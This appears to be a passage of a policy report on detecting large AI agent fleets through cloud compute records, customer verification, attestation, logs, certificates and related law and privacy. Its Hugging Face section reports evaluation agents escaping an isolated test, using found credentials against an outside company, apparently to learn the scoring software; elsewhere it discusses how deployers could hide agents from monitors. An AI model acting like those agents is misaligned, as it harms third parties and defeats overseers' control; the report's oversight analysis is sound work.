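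*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests agent detection directly, but on office computers. It presents software that a company can use to look for unapproved agents on its own machines. In a controlled trial, the software flagged agents that used the model services OpenRouter and Groq, as well as one that sent its requests through a relay. It did less well on an agent that called OpenAI's API, scoring three out of five. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan, and another that ran in a Linux system inside Windows. An employer can use such software because it can see which programs are running on its staff's computers, but a cloud company normally can't see this inside a customer's machines.

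To learn whether compute records can reveal agents, someone would have to run chat, batch jobs and agents on the same model and the same chips, and then let an opponent try to disguise the agents. Microsoft's data would be a good place to start, because it contains agents and chat side by side with the same measurements for each call. (Its coding service is an exception, since it logs tools and sessions instead of calls to models.)

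### How ready the measurements are

Ansari has rated the available methods in two papers. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, covers twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April, covers twenty that work through chips and data centres. The ratings most relevant to finding agents are:

| Measurement | Rating |
|---|---|
| Text tokens per request, including reasoning and cached text | Currently deployable |
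| Customer accounts and request logs | Currently deployable |
| Logging which parts of a sparse model each request uses | Near-term |
| Energy used by each request | Speculative |
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification from outside signals | Currently deployable if customers cooperate, near-term if they don't |
| Power use of a whole site | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
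| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |

*Beyond Training* calls the third row "workload classification", a term that usually means recognising a job from outside signals, but here the information comes from inside the model. Different kinds of request tend to activate different parts of a sparse model, known as experts, so a log of which experts are activated could show whether customers mostly want computer code or facts. Models already produce this information internally, but none of the companies Ansari examined offers it to customers. It would help an AI company that runs the model, but not a cloud company that only rents out the chips.

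Energy per request has the lowest rating because no AI company reports it and hardly anyone has studied it as an oversight tool. Meters for whole buildings are common, but dividing a chip's electricity use among the hundreds of requests in a batch is much harder.

*Beyond Training* rates fifteen of its twenty mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that at least one major company has the underlying technology in production. For example, OpenAI counts text tokens for billing, but nobody has shown that a regulator could use those counts to find agents run by someone who wants to avoid notice.

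Ansari addresses that problem separately by rating each of twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of opponent, from a casual user to a state that runs the models itself. None is adequate against the state. Seventeen fail completely because the state can run the model on its own machines and switch off any controls it doesn't want. Rate limits, signed tool calls and attestation of the machine that runs the model are the other three, and they give partial protection. Much of this reasoning applies to anyone with private hardware, though a small company with a few servers has fewer ways to forge a signature than a state does.

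The ratings rest on limited evidence. One author assigned them, mostly from four companies' documentation and earlier papers. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty inference mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The weighted kappa was 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The unweighted kappa, which gives no partial credit for near misses, was 0.53. With only seven items, one more disagreement would have changed either figure considerably.

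Some of the April ratings are also out of date. Ansari wrote then that no one had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Their results support the "near-term" rating for training, but there is still no comparable test for agents.

### Sharing measurements without sharing content

Suppose a regulator wants to know about customers who use more than 100,000 H100-hours a week. The simplest way to protect privacy is to report totals. The cloud company could report only that a customer used between 100,000 and 200,000 hours, and nothing about the customer's work. Even totals can reveal business information, since a competitor who learned that a customer's use had doubled in a week might guess that the customer had won a large client. Wide bands and long reporting periods reduce this risk. Cloud companies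 already have the records, so they could start sending these reports as soon as someone decided who should receive them.

If the reseller splits his 1,000 chips among four cloud companies, no single company's total will expose him. Each records 42,000 chip-hours a week, and only the sum of 168,000 exceeds the threshold. The companies can calculate this sum without revealing their own figures. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The regulator receives four numbers that are meaningless individually, but when it adds them up, the random parts cancel and leave 168,000. The mathematics is old and reliable, but it is difficult to ensure that all four companies know they are dealing with the same customer.

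Totals also can't show whether the chips were running agents. To show this, the deployer could use confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip runs a program that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The program would count sessions, tool calls and how many agents were active at once, delete the text and sign a weekly table of the counts. With attestation, the regulator could check that the agreed program had produced the table.

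Nvidia's H100 and B200 support confidential computing, and Google rents out machines that use it. But none of the four companies covered in *Beyond Training* offers it through its model API. Ansari therefore rates attested inference as near-term, and attributes its absence more to the companies' product decisions than to missing technology. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that no one had fully validated these techniques in production.

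A signed table can be accurate but incomplete, because the deployer could send some of its agents' requests to a second copy of the model that isn't connected to the counter. The cloud company can partly check for this using its billing records. If it billed the deployer for 1,000 chips and the table accounts for the work of only 100, it has good reason to ask about the other 900. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because chips in ordinary use may run at 10 to 30% of their peak speed, so a deployer could hide perhaps half its agents and explain the difference as inefficiency.

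Signed tool calls would not give a regulator an independent count, because outsiders can't verify the signatures and would have to take the company's word for the total. Google signs the reasoning and tool calls of some of its models, and Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, which lets each company confirm that its own model produced the text. Ansari rates the technique as currently deployable. Two stronger methods would let outsiders check individual answers, either with a certificate for each answer or with a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced it. Both still require research, and zero-knowledge proofs currently take far too much time and computation for the largest models.

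For private hardware, the report would have to come from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The monitoring software has to read the counters in a way the owner can't tamper with. The chip has to sign each reading together with a fresh random number, so the owner can't resend old readings from harmless work. And the machine has to prove that it started the genuine monitoring software, since the owner could otherwise install a version that reports all work as harmless.

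The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they aren't secured against tampering by the chip's owner. One proposal in Ansari's hardware paper would add up to 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors apiece. Together they would use about half a percent as many transistors as the H100's 80 billion, so there is room for them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Until then, the reseller could buy older chips that lack them.

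## Deciding which deployments to question and what proof to ask for

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses, but it usually can't tell whether the customer is running agents. The simplest way to find out is to ask. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest asking customers with large agent deployments for proof of visibility measures, such as identifiers and logs, but they don't say whom to ask first, what would count as proof, or what should happen to a customer who has none. Papers on overseeing AI companies through their compute providers supply many of the missing steps. Put together and adapted to agents, the procedure could look like this:

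1. The cloud company verifies who its large customers are.
2. It adds up the chip-hours of all accounts that belong to the same customer.
3. It flags customers who exceed a threshold and whose use looks like agents.
4. It asks them what they are running.
5. If they are running agents, it asks for proof of identifiers, logs and certification.
6. It closes the case, limits the service or reports the customer.

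All of these papers are proposals, so there is no record yet of how such a procedure works in practice.

### Identifying large customers

For the first step, Egan and Heim propose a know-your-customer scheme like the one banks use. The cloud company keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings when the total reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the company hasn't verified the customer before the total reaches the threshold, it cuts off access.

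To verify a company, the provider would collect its registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask what the company wants the chips for and whether it rents them to others. The last question matters for agents because the furniture maker's deployer may rent from a middleman, and the provider would otherwise know only the middleman.

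Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, and they left out inference. A lifetime total suits training because a training run ends. Agents can run for years, so under a lifetime limit of 100,000 H100-hours, a workshop with ten chips would reach it after about 14 months. A limit of 100,000 H100-hours per week avoids this problem but leaves the cloud company little time to investigate a customer. A customer with 1,000 chips would trigger the first warning after 50 hours and reach the limit about two days later, which is probably too soon for the company to find out who owns an unfamiliar foreign firm.

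The cloud company could start earlier, when the customer orders the chips. Egan and Heim expect this to work for training because customers negotiate orders worth tens of millions of dollars with a sales team. But at $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100-hours cost only $300,000, and a customer may be able to order that much without talking to anyone.

Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be far below the threshold or far above it. This seems less likely for businesses that deploy agents. The deployer of the purchasing agents needs about 320 chips today and may need 600 next year, and many other businesses will probably cross the threshold just as gradually.

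*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) covers models in use and suggests concentrating on riskier customers, such as new ones who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. This would avoid questioning a hospital that has rented chips for years, but it could miss a large group of agents that finishes quickly, like the 10,000 that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on its fluid proof.

### Adding up one customer's accounts

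A threshold is of little use if a customer can stay below it by opening more accounts. Banks have had this problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large sums between days or accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

A cloud company can add up a customer's accounts mostly by comparing its own records. Two accounts with the same owner, payment card or office address probably belong together. Shell companies make this harder. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to name their real owners would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

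When the accounts are at different cloud companies, someone has to combine the figures. Chan and colleagues point to the US regulator of futures markets, which collects identifying information about large traders to add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A regulator could do the same for compute, though it would then hold a list of every large customer.

Alternatively, two cloud companies could use private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without revealing any others. Both need to have recorded the customer under the same identifier, such as a company registration number. Competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other about their customers, but Egan and Heim think regulators might allow a carefully designed exchange, because regulators have already said that companies may share information about cyber threats.

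*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, because a customer who moves between providers leaves each one with only part of the total. Each provider can still see the full speed while the customer is there. A cloud company that sees a customer keeping 1,000 chips busy can ask about them even if the customer leaves before the weekly total is large.

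### Most flags could be wrong

Suppose there are 100,000 large accounts, and 200 of them run fleets of agents that they haven't disclosed. A test flags 90% of these fleets and, by mistake, 2% of the other accounts. The result is

0.90 × 200 = 180 correct flags
0.02 × 99,800 = 1,996 false alarms.

Only about 8% of the 2,176 flags correctly identify an undisclosed fleet. If each case takes ten hours of work by the cloud company and the customer, finding one such fleet takes about 120 hours.

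In general, if a share *b* of accounts run undisclosed fleets, and the test flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In this example, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18% for half of the flags to be right. All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often a test for agents would be wrong. But undisclosed fleets are probably rare among large accounts.

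The cloud company can improve the result in several ways, each of which lets more fleets escape:

| Procedure | Correct flags | False alarms | Share right | Fleets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 180 | 1,996 | 8% | 20 |
| A stricter test that flags 60% of fleets and 0.2% of other accounts | 120 | 200 | 38% | 80 |
| A higher size threshold that leaves 10,000 accounts, 80 of them with undisclosed fleets | 72 | 198 | 27% | 128 |
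| An independent second check that confirms 90% of fleets and 5% of false alarms | 162 | 100 | 62% | 38 |
| A second check that confirms 90% of fleets and half of the false alarms | 162 | 998 | 14% | 38 |

The second check looks best, but only if it makes different mistakes from the test. Suppose the test flags a film studio because its chips are busy day and night. A second check based on power use would probably flag the studio again, while reading its contract might resolve the question immediately.

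Monitoring what a customer's software does could provide more independent evidence. Goemans and colleagues describe how this might work when the cloud company hosts the model. An automated system would scan a selected group of customers and keep logs only when a very accurate filter found signs of a particular misuse, such as work on pathogens. If the customer rents chips and runs its own model, the cloud company can't do this without reading confidential data. Confidential computing might eventually help, but the legal and commercial doubts about monitoring would remain.

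Repeating the test also adds false alarms. If the cloud company runs it every month and the errors are independent, an honest customer has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But the same customers would probably trigger false alarms each time, because their work resembles that of agents. The cloud company could then record the film studio's explanation and stop asking until something changes.

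A dishonest customer can also supply an explanation, so the company would still need to check some closed cases. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests spot checks, similar to tax audits. If the company picked 5% of closed cases at random every three months, a customer who had lied would have an 81% chance of avoiding a check in the first year. Spot checks on this scale would deter lying only if the penalty were severe.

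### What to ask and what counts as proof

A flag is a good reason to ask a question, but not to take other action. The cloud company can start with a short one: what are the chips for, and if they run agents, roughly how many, for whom and with how much context? It needs the context figure to compare the number of agents with the number of chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes collecting such declarations before or during the rental and comparing them with the machines' records. If the declaration fits the records, the company can usually close the case. A declaration is useful even if the company can't fully verify it, because a customer who claims to be rendering films will have trouble explaining traffic to thousands of online shops.

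Suppose the deployer of the purchasing agents has grown to 1,000 chips and truthfully answers that it runs 6,000 agent instances for 2,000 businesses. The cloud company then asks for proof:

| Proof | How the cloud company could check it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | It picks 50 agents from the deployer's list and has each sign a fresh random number | Agents that aren't on the list |
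| Logs | The deployer sends it a hash of each day's log, so that nobody can change the log later without detection | Actions that the deployer never logged |
| Certification | It confirms that the certificates are current and cover this use | Changes in behaviour since the certifier's tests |

The sample of 50 is large enough to expose a carelessly kept list. If a tenth of the listed agents had no working identifier, the chance that all 50 would pass would be about 0.5%. But the deployer controls its agents' keys, so it could sign for agents that don't exist. The sample also can't reveal agents that the deployer left off the list.

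To look for unlisted agents, the cloud company could compare the list with the number of chips. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, 6,000 agents need about 320 H100s with short contexts and 3,200 with long ones. The deployer's 1,000 chips fall well within that range, but they could also run 12,000 agents, half of them unlisted, if most had short contexts. The comparison can expose only a very large gap between the number of agents listed and the number running.

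The hashes let the cloud company keep the deployer from changing its logs unnoticed, without learning what any furniture maker bought. If a shop later complains about an order, the deployer can give an investigator the log for that day, and the investigator can check it against the hash. Someone still has to check that the log was complete when it was hashed. An outside auditor is better placed to do this than a cloud company, which shouldn't read its customers' purchase records and may compete with some of them.

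No certifier issues certificates for the absence of agents, so customers who don't run them need another way to prove it. The film studio can offer a contract, a description of its software or a short visit by an auditor. The cloud company should accept ordinary business evidence like this, or the burden of proof will fall most heavily on the 1,996 customers it flagged by mistake.

### Closing the case, limiting service or reporting

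If the answer and the proof are good enough, the cloud company closes the case and notes what would reopen it, such as the number of chips doubling. If the deployer runs agents honestly but has no identifiers for them, the company could give it three months to introduce them. Cutting off the deployer immediately would halt purchasing at 2,000 businesses that had done nothing wrong.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud companies can easily close an account because they control the hardware, but they can't currently stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. For the same reason, a company can't halt only the suspicious agents on an account. It can reduce the number of chips the account uses, refuse to rent out more, or suspend the whole account while it investigates.

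O'Brien and colleagues show how to make such limits less harmful. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI company raises the number of requests each user can make, then discovers that people are misusing its model. It restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. A cloud company could keep a similar list of exempt customers, so that a false alarm doesn't take a hospital's software offline.

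A customer might reasonably need a week to collect the proof described above, but harm can happen much faster. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a direct line between law enforcement and cloud companies for emergencies. Police could use it to ask who had rented the machines behind an attack and to have those machines shut down, without waiting for any threshold to be reached.

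Banking offers some lessons about when to report a customer. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported.

So a reporting duty probably needs penalties to work, but if the law punishes cloud companies only for missed cases, not for needless reports, their safest course is to report every flag. In the example, a regulator would then receive 2,176 reports, 1,996 of them about customers with no undisclosed agents. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests reporting only when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For agents, these grounds could be a false declaration, forged certificates or a refusal to answer. The customer also needs a way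 to appeal, as with wrongly revoked certificates.

The cost is hard to predict. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. They expect their scheme to be much cheaper because it would affect only a handful of companies that train the largest models. A scheme for agents would lose much of that advantage if it covered 100,000 accounts.

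### Deployments that nobody would question

Some large deployments would never reach the first step, such as those split among providers that don't combine their figures. Owners of private hardware have no provider to question them, and customers who rent from a provider in a country without such rules may face no questions either. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that strict rules in one country could push risky projects towards countries with less scrutiny, and it calls for an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering.

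These gaps matter most for people with something to hide, because a fraudster has much more reason than an honest deployer to change providers to avoid a few questions. The 200 undisclosed fleets in the example might therefore belong largely to businesses that had never heard of the requirement.

Goemans and colleagues warn that even a cloud company that watches a machine closely may not notice harmful use. They think compute patterns could in principle reveal tasks that attract criminals and benefit greatly from a lot of inference, such as searching software for security holes. But security firms do the same work for their clients, and the two could look identical from outside.

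This is a convincing argument against expecting the procedure to find criminals, but a weaker one against using it to find out who runs very many agents, since the cloud company measures size. Some harms come from size. If someone used 50,000 agents to reserve stock at thousands of shops, each agent's behaviour might look innocent, and the number of chips could be the first sign that one customer was behind them. But a customer using 50 agents to break into a bank would look to the cloud company like any other small customer with an ordinary bill.

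### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because it involved many agents and did real harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Roughly 700 agents took part, from a group of about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't approved.

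Compute totals would almost certainly not have revealed the attack. With the 70-billion-parameter model and long contexts, 1,200 agents need about 640 H100s. Over the three days of the attack, 11 to 13 July, they would use about 46,000 H100-hours, less than the first warning level of 50,000. OpenAI's models are probably larger, so the true figure could be several times higher, but OpenAI as a whole would exceed any such threshold every week anyway. If it used the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, the evaluation would have taken up about 0.1% of them, too little to notice in the total.

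Asking OpenAI what it was running wouldn't have helped much either. It could have answered truthfully that it was training models, serving customers and testing agents in isolation. The procedure depends on the customer knowing what its agents are doing, and OpenAI was wrong about that. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, a goal that wouldn't have appeared in any declaration of purpose.

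Certificates would probably have failed as a warning too. A certifier could have confirmed, correctly at the time, that the agents belonged to OpenAI and that their permitted targets were all inside the test. The agents then used working Hugging Face credentials they had found, so Hugging Face had no reason to ask for a certificate. Requiring proof of a matching private key might have helped, but that protection doesn't depend on certifying agents.

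Identifiers might have helped afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the agents' requests had carried an OpenAI identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. OpenAI's network would have had to add the identifier, since agents that ignore the limits of a test may also omit it. An isolated test isn't supposed to send requests outside, so its designers could easily have seen no need for such a system.

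The most useful record would probably have been the simplest one, the log of internet traffic that cloud companies already keep. If OpenAI had declared these machines isolated, any connection from them to an outside company would have contradicted the declaration, regardless of the number of agents or chips. This check needs no classifier and should cause few false alarms, but it could fail if the agents reached the internet through another machine that was allowed to use it.

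An independent party would also have to review the record. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to AI companies that use their own data centres, so they can't avoid questions by calling the use internal. It warns that when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. It recommends extra outside scrutiny in such cases and a scheme to protect whistleblowers.

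## Who could require these systems, and at what cost to privacy and competition

If one cloud company demands lists, logs and certificates from the furniture maker's deployer and a rival demands nothing, the deployer will probably move to the rival. A shop has more freedom to ask for certificates, because it can refuse credit to agents without them and still sell to those agents for payment in advance. Certificates could therefore spread without a law, but cloud companies probably won't question customers about compute unless a law requires it. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires agents in general to carry certificates or cloud companies to look for large groups of agents, though several rules come close.

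### Laws on compute

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), rests on a 2021 executive order. The Bureau compared the required customer identification programmes to know-your-customer rules in other industries. The requirement would apply whatever customers use the machines for, including running agents. A separate duty to report customers to the government would apply only when they train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

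The proposal met strong opposition. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal's definition of cloud services covered even companies that only speed up websites or look up domain names, and violations could carry criminal penalties. The internet infrastructure group i2Coalition (2024) warned of harm to users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), shared the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective.

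The department doesn't appear to have finalised or withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, so no cloud company has to identify its customers under this proposal. The legal basis for such a requirement survives because the president extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order for another year in March 2026. The notice of that extension, The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), also records the revocation of the 2023 order on AI, which was the basis for the training reports.

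A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't buy. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a large amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), in one data centre or several linked ones.

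A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip
12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, 760 H100s can run about 1,400 agents with long contexts or 14,000 with short ones. Because the rule covers running models as well as training them, it is the closest rule in force to a compute threshold for agents, though its purpose is quite different.

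The rule also makes data centres check their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip supplier should keep records of how the data centre verifies who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping the chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies in the listed countries must identify the end users. A data centre in Malaysia would therefore have to find out who a middleman is acting for.

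But nobody has to ask whether those users run agents. Only an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online shops, depends on what the chips are used for. A customer who claims it will have to show somehow that its chips are doing that kind of work. None of this applies to the hinge reseller, because he has no ties to a listed country and needs only 48 chips.

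The rule may also change, because the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and its legal authority is in doubt. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export rules don't cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority.

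The House of Representatives passed that bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had still not passed it in mid-November (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). A companion proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and tell the government if they suspect diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Location tracking could help a government find chips that no cloud company reports, but it can't show what those chips are running.

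The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has to test the model and report serious incidents. The count includes computation for producing training data and for later rounds of training, but not ordinary inference, so a deployer could run agents on 1,000 H100s for ten years without adding to it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and may consider its autonomy and the tools it can use. In either case, the duties fall on the developer, who doesn't have to report how many agents other people run.

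### Rules and guidance on agents and auditors

The AI Act does cover some individual agents, because its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so it must keep automatic logs and a human must be able to oversee it. The company using it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties don't start until December 2027, under an amendment that National Law Review described in July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Buying hinges isn't on the high-risk list. Another part of the Act requires AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, but an order that goes straight to a shop's software doesn't involve a person at the shop.

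The text of California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. A registry could help the hinge shop find out whether a certifier exists and who runs it, though registration alone wouldn't show that the certifier tests agents well. An audit of a developer covers how the company works and perhaps its models, but not the tools and spending limits that the furniture maker has given its agent.

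On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord gives nobody a right to enforce these promises, and it applies to companies rather than individual agents, so a shop can't use it to check an agent.

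In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework, which is voluntary, advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to keep humans accountable for them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report paid for by the Australian government, sorts systems of interacting agents by how much governance the agents share. The purchasing agent and its sub-agents are under "singular" governance if one company controls them all. A marketplace with common rules for its members is "federated". An independent shop that receives an order from an unknown agent is in an "open environment", which has no central authority. The further an agent goes from its own organisation, the less that organisation can do alone. The report names agent identity standards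 as one of the missing pieces, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

So the binding rules for cloud companies don't cover agents, and the existing guidance on agents is voluntary. A government could close this gap in several ways.

### Who pays and who stays outside

| Route | Who bears the cost | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Companies that expect more customers or fewer losses | Anyone who would rather not be identified |
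| Purchasing rules | Suppliers, and then the public buyer through higher prices | Companies that don't sell to that buyer |
| Reduced liability | Compliant users, and victims if they receive less compensation | People who don't expect to be caught or can't pay damages |
| Duties on high-risk services only | Those services and their customers | Large numbers of agents doing ordinary things |
| General mandates | Every business that uses agents | Lawbreakers, and foreign deployers out of the government's reach |

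Chan and colleagues suggest starting with **voluntary standards**, because experience could show where visibility measures are worth having before anyone writes them into law. They acknowledge that voluntary standards would do little about malicious users. Reid and colleagues look for gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Questions about compute are probably one such gap, since a cautious cloud company would lose customers to less cautious competitors.

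**Purchasing rules** make certification a condition of selling to the government, instead of punishing companies that lack it. Suppose a city buys school furniture and requires suppliers to use only certified purchasing agents. If certification costs a supplier €9,000, that is 1.8% of a €500,000 contract but 45% of a €20,000 one. Small workshops would stop bidding unless the city applied the rule only to large contracts or accepted certificates they already had for other customers.

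**Reduced liability** rewards users who adopt the measures. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law and economics of people who act for others. Kolt argues that the usual ways of keeping such people honest, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may fail with AI agents that act very fast and make decisions no one can interpret. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure, with liability as one of its principles. Since a fine can't deter software, the penalty has to reach the people who build or use it.

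Suppose the furniture maker has a chance *q* each year of owing damages *L* for something its agent does, and the law cuts the damages by a share *r* if it has kept proper identifiers and logs. If the measures cost *c* a year, it gains by adopting them when

*c* < *q* × *L* × *r*.

With *q* = 2%, *L* = €200,000 and *r* = 50%, the furniture maker would pay up to €2,000 a year. But if its agent causes the damage, the injured shop recovers only €100,000 and bears the other €100,000 itself, although it had no say in whether the agent was safe.

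Reducing fines avoids this problem, because fines go to the state. Chan and colleagues cite US health-privacy rules, under which a company that complies with certain standards can have its fines reduced. They also cite a 2023 US government strategy that proposed shielding companies with good cybersecurity from private lawsuits, but that would leave victims to bear the loss. A legislature could also leave damages unchanged and require a user without logs to prove that her agent did not cause the harm.

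None of this influences a swindler whose company has no assets. He doesn't expect to pay damages, so *L* is close to zero for him and a discount is worth almost nothing to him.

**Duties on high-risk services** concentrate the burden where a single bad action could be disastrous. Chan and colleagues would prioritize dangerous services, such as pathogen laboratories, and business uses over personal ones. They add that a law could cover only businesses above a certain size. This protects most people's privacy, but it misses harm caused by large numbers of agents, such as the reseller's 900 instances reserving hinges.

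In principle, general mandates cover the most agents, but a shop enforcing one would still have to recognise agents that hide, as it did before. A general mandate also produces the most records about people who have done nothing wrong.

Purchasing rules and duties on dangerous services seem the better way to introduce certificates, since they create demand without forcing everyone to take part. A compute-tracking rule works better as a mandate limited to very large customers. It would bind all cloud companies equally, so none would lose business by asking customers for information, and it would not affect the great majority of customers.

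### The case against on privacy

Suppose a woman uses one agent for most of her errands. In one week it books an appointment with an oncologist, asks a lawyer about divorce and cancels a holiday. Each business checks with the certifier that the agent's certificate is still valid. The certifier never sees the messages, but it can guess a good deal about her life from the names of the three businesses and the times of the checks. The agent's deployer can learn these details directly because it processes the messages.

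Chan and colleagues make this objection in general terms. If agents take over many of the things people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. It could also be easier to collect. A person who visits a doctor, a lawyer and a travel agent leaves information with each of them, but if her AI agent handles all three tasks, the information all passes through one deployer. Governments could demand it from that deployer, or the deployer could use it for its own purposes.

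The market for compute is also concentrated in a handful of suppliers, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would be equivalent to monitoring much of society. Counting chips reveals little by itself, but a company that has to explain how it uses them may end up handing over contracts, customer lists and logs. Attackers would want these records, and a cloud company with poor security could expose people who had never heard of it.

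Certificates add the power to exclude. If trains, banks and shops deal only with certified agents, whoever can revoke a certificate can shut a person out of much of ordinary life. A government could punish a journalist without arresting her by having the certifier suspend her agent for "suspicious activity" and letting the appeal take months. Someone who expects this might stop contacting an opposition party or a union through an agent, even if nobody ever looks at their records.

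A logging law would also end agreements by AI companies to store no data for some business customers, or limit that protection to customers who can afford to run their own models.

### How far the safeguards go

**Tiered access** gives each party only the information it needs. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed a record is from how many records someone may see. A regulator might receive statistics by default, search records with names removed after getting approval, and learn one user's identity only after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an outside adjudicator. This protects well against a curious official or a shop that wants to know more about its customers, but not against the company that holds the full records.

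Removing names from records also protects people less than it seems. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with the names removed. Knowing the shop and the day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. An agent's records contain far more than four actions, so regulators should treat them as personal data even without names.

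**Aggregation** works much better when the question is how many agents there are. With a method called differential privacy, the cloud company adds a small random number to each total before publishing it. For any two sets of records *D* and *D*′ that differ in one customer, the method *M* guarantees for every set of possible answers *S* that

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

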